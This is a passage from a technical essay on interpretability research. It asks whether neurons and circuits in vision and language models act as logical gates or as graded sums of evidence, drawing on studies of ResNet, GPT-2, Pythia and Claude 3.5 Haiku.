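This is XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. With graded inputs, the same circuit measures how clearly the head faces one way rather than the other. For example, inputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6. Olah and colleagues claim only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, and they mention other connections that bypass the two pathways.

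The researchers gradually varied the input for simpler neurons that detect curves. Images that made these neurons fire moderately usually showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. As the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. For the car and the dog head, they relied mainly on the weights and example images, and left editing the dog-head circuit for later work. The essay's best-tested units are therefore graded, and the logical descriptions apply to circuits the researchers had tested less.

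### Formulas for single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for logical descriptions of neurons. They studied 512 neurons near the end of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes, using images in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then searched for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched those places.

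The search starts with single labels, keeps the ten best formulas at each step and tries to extend them. It scores each formula by the overlap between the places marked for the neuron and the places that fit the formula, using the same measure that Bolik and colleagues used for active sets.

One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A formula with ten labels raised the overlap to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to many kinds of sports field, but not football fields. Another neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across all neurons, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

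Even the longer formulas therefore match the neurons poorly. Some improvement was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can keep the short one if it finds nothing better. The search might also miss better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only a few candidates at each step doesn't guarantee finding the best formula, and proposes a search that does.

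Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the labels had no obvious connection in meaning but the objects looked alike. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. The OR lists objects that resemble one another in one respect. The neuron itself may respond to a single graded visual property, which the search could describe only with a logical formula.

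The formulas do predict some of the network's mistakes. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in several networks. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One of its neurons responds to "nobody" in the second sentence. The model correctly labeled "The ladies are cooking" as following from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", but it labeled "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

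Reducing activations to on or off at the start removes the information needed to distinguish a gate from a weighted sum. Mu and Andreas came closest to testing intermediate strengths when they varied the size of objects pasted into an image. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the network answer "clean room", but when a pasted object was too small, the answer usually didn't change. This is consistent with a network that weighs evidence before choosing an answer, but also with a strict detector that needs an object of a minimum size.

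### The formula depends on the range

Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, wheels and windows, each either 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations will describe it as "wheels AND windows", while one who counts every activation above zero will describe it as "wheels OR windows". Looking only at the middle value gives XOR, "wheels or windows but not both". Each formula is accurate for the range it covers, even though the neuron only adds its inputs.

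La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that a neuron's best formula changes with its activation strength in real networks. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-label formula for each. Higher ranges tended to have more specific formulas. For example, one neuron responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose.

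In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons examined had labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which cover nearly every image. The search produced similar labels for untrained networks, so it probably returns them when there is no pattern to find. Yet the average overlap was highest in this range, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 in the top range. A logical formula can therefore fit well simply because it covers so many images.

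Combining the activation ranges also made neurons look less coherent. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas, who looked at the strongest activations, found 31%. One neuron's formulas included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. The researchers warn that these judgments are subjective.

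This study covers intermediate activations of the neuron being described, but its labels mark each concept as either present or absent at each point in an image. It can therefore show that a neuron isn't a simple on/off detector, but not how the neuron would combine concepts present to different degrees, such as faint wheels and clear windows.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

To find gates in a circuit, researchers have to intervene on the connections between its parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025) did this in the smallest version of GPT-2, mainly for the task of choosing "Mary" as the person who receives the drink. They used a normal prompt and a corrupted one, in which "Alice" replaces the second "John".

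Chen and colleagues tested each connection in two ways. In a removal test, the model runs on the normal prompt, but one connection carries the activation from the corrupted prompt. In a restoration test, the model runs on the corrupted prompt, but one connection carries the normal activation. The table shows how these tests affect a part of the network with two inputs of strength 1. They call a part that sums its inputs an ADDER.

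| Gate | Output after removing one input | Output after restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| OR | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | falls from 2 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Removal reveals the inputs to an AND gate, restoration reveals the inputs to an OR gate, and both tests reveal the inputs to an ADDER. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled each connection by which tests found it. Most earlier searches used only removal, so they could miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate, because one input keeps the gate on when the other is gone.

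To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same part of the network and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, and a much larger effect for ADDERs. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. These results match the labels partly because of how the researchers assigned them, particularly for OR gates, whose connections had already shown no effect in the earlier removal test.

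The roles of the connected parts are more independent evidence. AND gates mostly joined parts with different functions. For instance, an attention head that continues earlier patterns needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and one that tracks the previous word. OR gates mostly joined parts with the same function, which could act as backups for one another. ADDERs often combined early and late layers and had the largest effect on the output.

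The number of gates of each kind is less informative, because it depends on the search method. In GPT-2, one method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDERs. These counts therefore can't show what proportion of the model's computation is logical.

Chen and colleagues tested each connection only at its normal or corrupted activation, not at intermediate strengths. Their example of an AND gate uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where $x$ is the sum of two inputs, which is the neuron from the start of this section. With normal inputs of 1, it counts as an AND gate under their tests. If the normal inputs were 2 instead, its output would be 3 with both inputs and 1 with either alone. Removing or restoring one input would then change the output, so the same weights would count as an ADDER.

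The three labels also don't include XOR. Changing either input of an XOR gate changes its output in both tests, so the procedure would label it an ADDER, though XOR is the least additive of the simple gates. Comparing the effect of removing one input with that of removing both would reveal the mistake, since removing both restores the original output.

### From Dallas to Austin

The parts of GPT-2's circuits are mostly attention heads and whole layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for circuits made of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder with 30 million latents to reproduce the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. For a given prompt, they traced how much the active latents contributed to one another and to the next word.

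In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the researchers' diagram, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The Texas latents and a group of latents that promotes the names of capitals then both support "Austin". The diagram also includes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

Because the diagram describes the transcoder's version of the model, the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents. Suppressing the latents for the word "capital" did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and turned on California latents found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

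The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step whose contents can be replaced, but it doesn't show that the next step combines "Texas" and "capital" with an AND gate. A contribution diagram for one prompt would look much the same for an AND gate and for a sum, because in both cases each input supports the output when both are present.

The suppression experiments give some evidence of summed cues. The model named other state capitals when Dallas was suppressed, and gave answers that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed. If "Austin" needed both inputs and neither did anything else, removing Dallas shouldn't leave a preference for capitals, so the remaining cue evidently has an effect of its own. But the model could still contain an AND gate for "Austin" alongside a separate, weaker preference for capitals in general.

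Lindsey and colleagues suppressed latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation. This goes further than removing a latent by setting it to zero, and it produces negative activations, which never occur on ordinary text. Suppression can therefore make a graded contribution look essential. In the wheels-and-windows neuron, for example, when windows are at 1.5, removing wheels leaves an output of 0.5, but setting wheels to −1 reduces the output to zero.

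Some replacements for Texas, all of them places that aren't U.S. states, needed a stronger intervention than California did. The researchers suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit. The circuit may therefore accept inputs by degree, with states as the best examples. It is hard to be sure, because two groups of latents can differ in strength for reasons unrelated to meaning.

These results come from examples that worked. The researchers say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

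### Skipping the middle step

The capital question has the form $g(f(x))$, where $f$ takes Dallas to Texas and $g$ takes Texas to Austin. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes models that sometimes compute the middle answer first and sometimes go straight to the final one, with no detectable sign of the middle answer. Models seem to mostly take the direct route when a single linear map can take the input vectors to the answer vectors.

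A correct answer therefore doesn't show which route the model took. If a model goes straight from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should change nothing, because the model never uses Texas. If both routes are active, as in Claude, the replacement has to outweigh the shortcut. The strength it needs depends on both how strong the shortcut is and how the model combines a state with the word "capital".

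Detecting a representation of Texas in a model's activations doesn't show how the model gets from Texas to Austin. A weak representation might be enough if other cues already favour Austin, or the step might fail completely below some threshold. Only an experiment that varies the representation's strength can distinguish these cases.

### Adding up clues about the Colosseum

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that a model can recall a single fact by adding up several partial cues. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an openly available language model, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

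Some of the model's attention heads take information from the subject, here the Colosseum, and promote things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome, regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads take information from the relation and promote many countries, including wrong ones. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also promote answers of the right kind.

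The correct answer has to fit both the subject and the relation, but adding two cues can be enough to find it. The scores here are invented.

| Possible answer | From "Colosseum" | From "country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Italy has the highest total even though neither cue alone favours it. Because the model chooses the answer with the highest score, adding the cues works almost like an AND. As with the single neuron, a strong cue can make up for a missing one. If the subject gave Rome a score of 5, the model would answer "Rome".

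The model's other likely answers fit this account. Chughtai and colleagues found that its high-ranking wrong answers include some connected with the subject, such as Rome, and some that fit the relation, such as Spain. A strict AND gate would not raise either kind above unrelated words.

The finding is that the model's parts contribute different kinds of information, and that most can't produce the right answer alone. The addition itself is expected, because a language model calculates its word scores from a running total of its parts' contributions, and this last step is nearly linear. The contributions would add up however the model had worked them out.

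The subject and relation can still interact before the final sum. How strongly the subject heads attend to the subject sometimes depends on the relation. In the mixed heads, information about the subject has already reached the words of the relation. Preliminary results also suggest that in larger models, what the relation heads promote depends more on the subject, so addition may describe Pythia-2.8b better than it describes larger models.

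Chughtai and colleagues measured contributions on a continuous scale, but mainly as they occur in ordinary prompts, without strengthening one cue while weakening another. Their main measurements therefore show that the cues are graded, but not how strong a subject cue would have to be to override a relation cue.

They also explain why earlier circuit studies could miss half the evidence. In the sentence about Mary and John, researchers usually measure how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. Ma and colleagues used the same measure, so their small additivity residual for this task covers only the choice between the names.

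### Adding numbers with rough guesses

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" even for arithmetic, where exact rules should make a logical procedure easiest to find. The bag is a collection of neurons that each recognise a simple numerical pattern and promote the answers that go with it. One neuron, for example, most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05". The paper assigns it two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. But the neuron's ten most promoted numbers also include 948 and 891, which fit neither. Sorting neurons into types this way leaves out how strongly each one responds.

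Lindsey and colleagues later found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of latents estimates that the answer is near 92. Another computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The table shows how adding scores could produce this answer, using invented scores that fall by 0.05 for each step away from 92.

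| Possible answer | Near 92 | Ends in 5 | Total | Total if the last-digit cue is only 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 92 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.95 |

The sum gives the exact answer when the last-digit cue is strong, even though one of its parts is only a rough guess, but it gives 92 when the cue is weak. The same graded procedure can therefore look like exact arithmetic or like guessing, depending on how strong its inputs are.

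Some latents in this circuit resemble logical rules. The researchers recorded each latent's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which is as close to a full truth table as any of these studies comes. The latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like a row in a memorised addition table. Other latents respond to a range of nearby numbers. The test varies the numbers in the prompt, but not how strongly the model represents them.

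The addition-table latent also works outside explicit sums. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which makes the publication year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the latent for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the model's prediction to 1998. The latent is compositional in a useful sense, because it makes the same contribution in very different texts.

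A latent's effect on the final answer can vary with the type of expression. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Other latents, which recognise the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. Someone who learned what the 4 + 5 latents do from simple sums would wrongly predict "9" here.

### Turning two inputs up and down

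An experiment on opposites by Lindsey and colleagues comes closest among these studies to testing intermediate strengths directly. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, while suppressing the latents for antonyms and turning on latents for synonyms. The answer changed to a synonym only when the synonym latents were at about four times their normal strength, and this threshold was roughly the same in all three languages.

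A crossover like this can happen without a gate. The model outputs the word with the highest score, so a synonym has to overtake the antonym at some point even if its score rises smoothly. The researchers also think the antonym latents work partly by changing where attention heads attend, an effect their diagrams don't show.

To identify the rule, researchers would have to vary two inputs at once and measure the latent or neuron that receives them. Four possible rules agree whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. The table compares them on three pairs of inputs with the same total.

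| Rule | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate (both inputs at least 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the Dallas circuit, the two inputs could be the latents for Texas and for "say a capital", and the output could be the activation of the "say Austin" latents. If the output stays the same as one input rises and the other falls, the circuit adds the inputs as weighted evidence, but if the output switches off as soon as either input is weak, the circuit works as an AND gate.

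The researchers would also need to know how strong the inputs are on ordinary text. If neither input ever exceeds 1 there, the wheels-and-windows neuron never responds to wheels or windows alone. In practice it works as an AND gate on that text, although its response is still graded when both are present. It stops working as an AND gate when someone steers the model by raising a single input to several times its normal strength.
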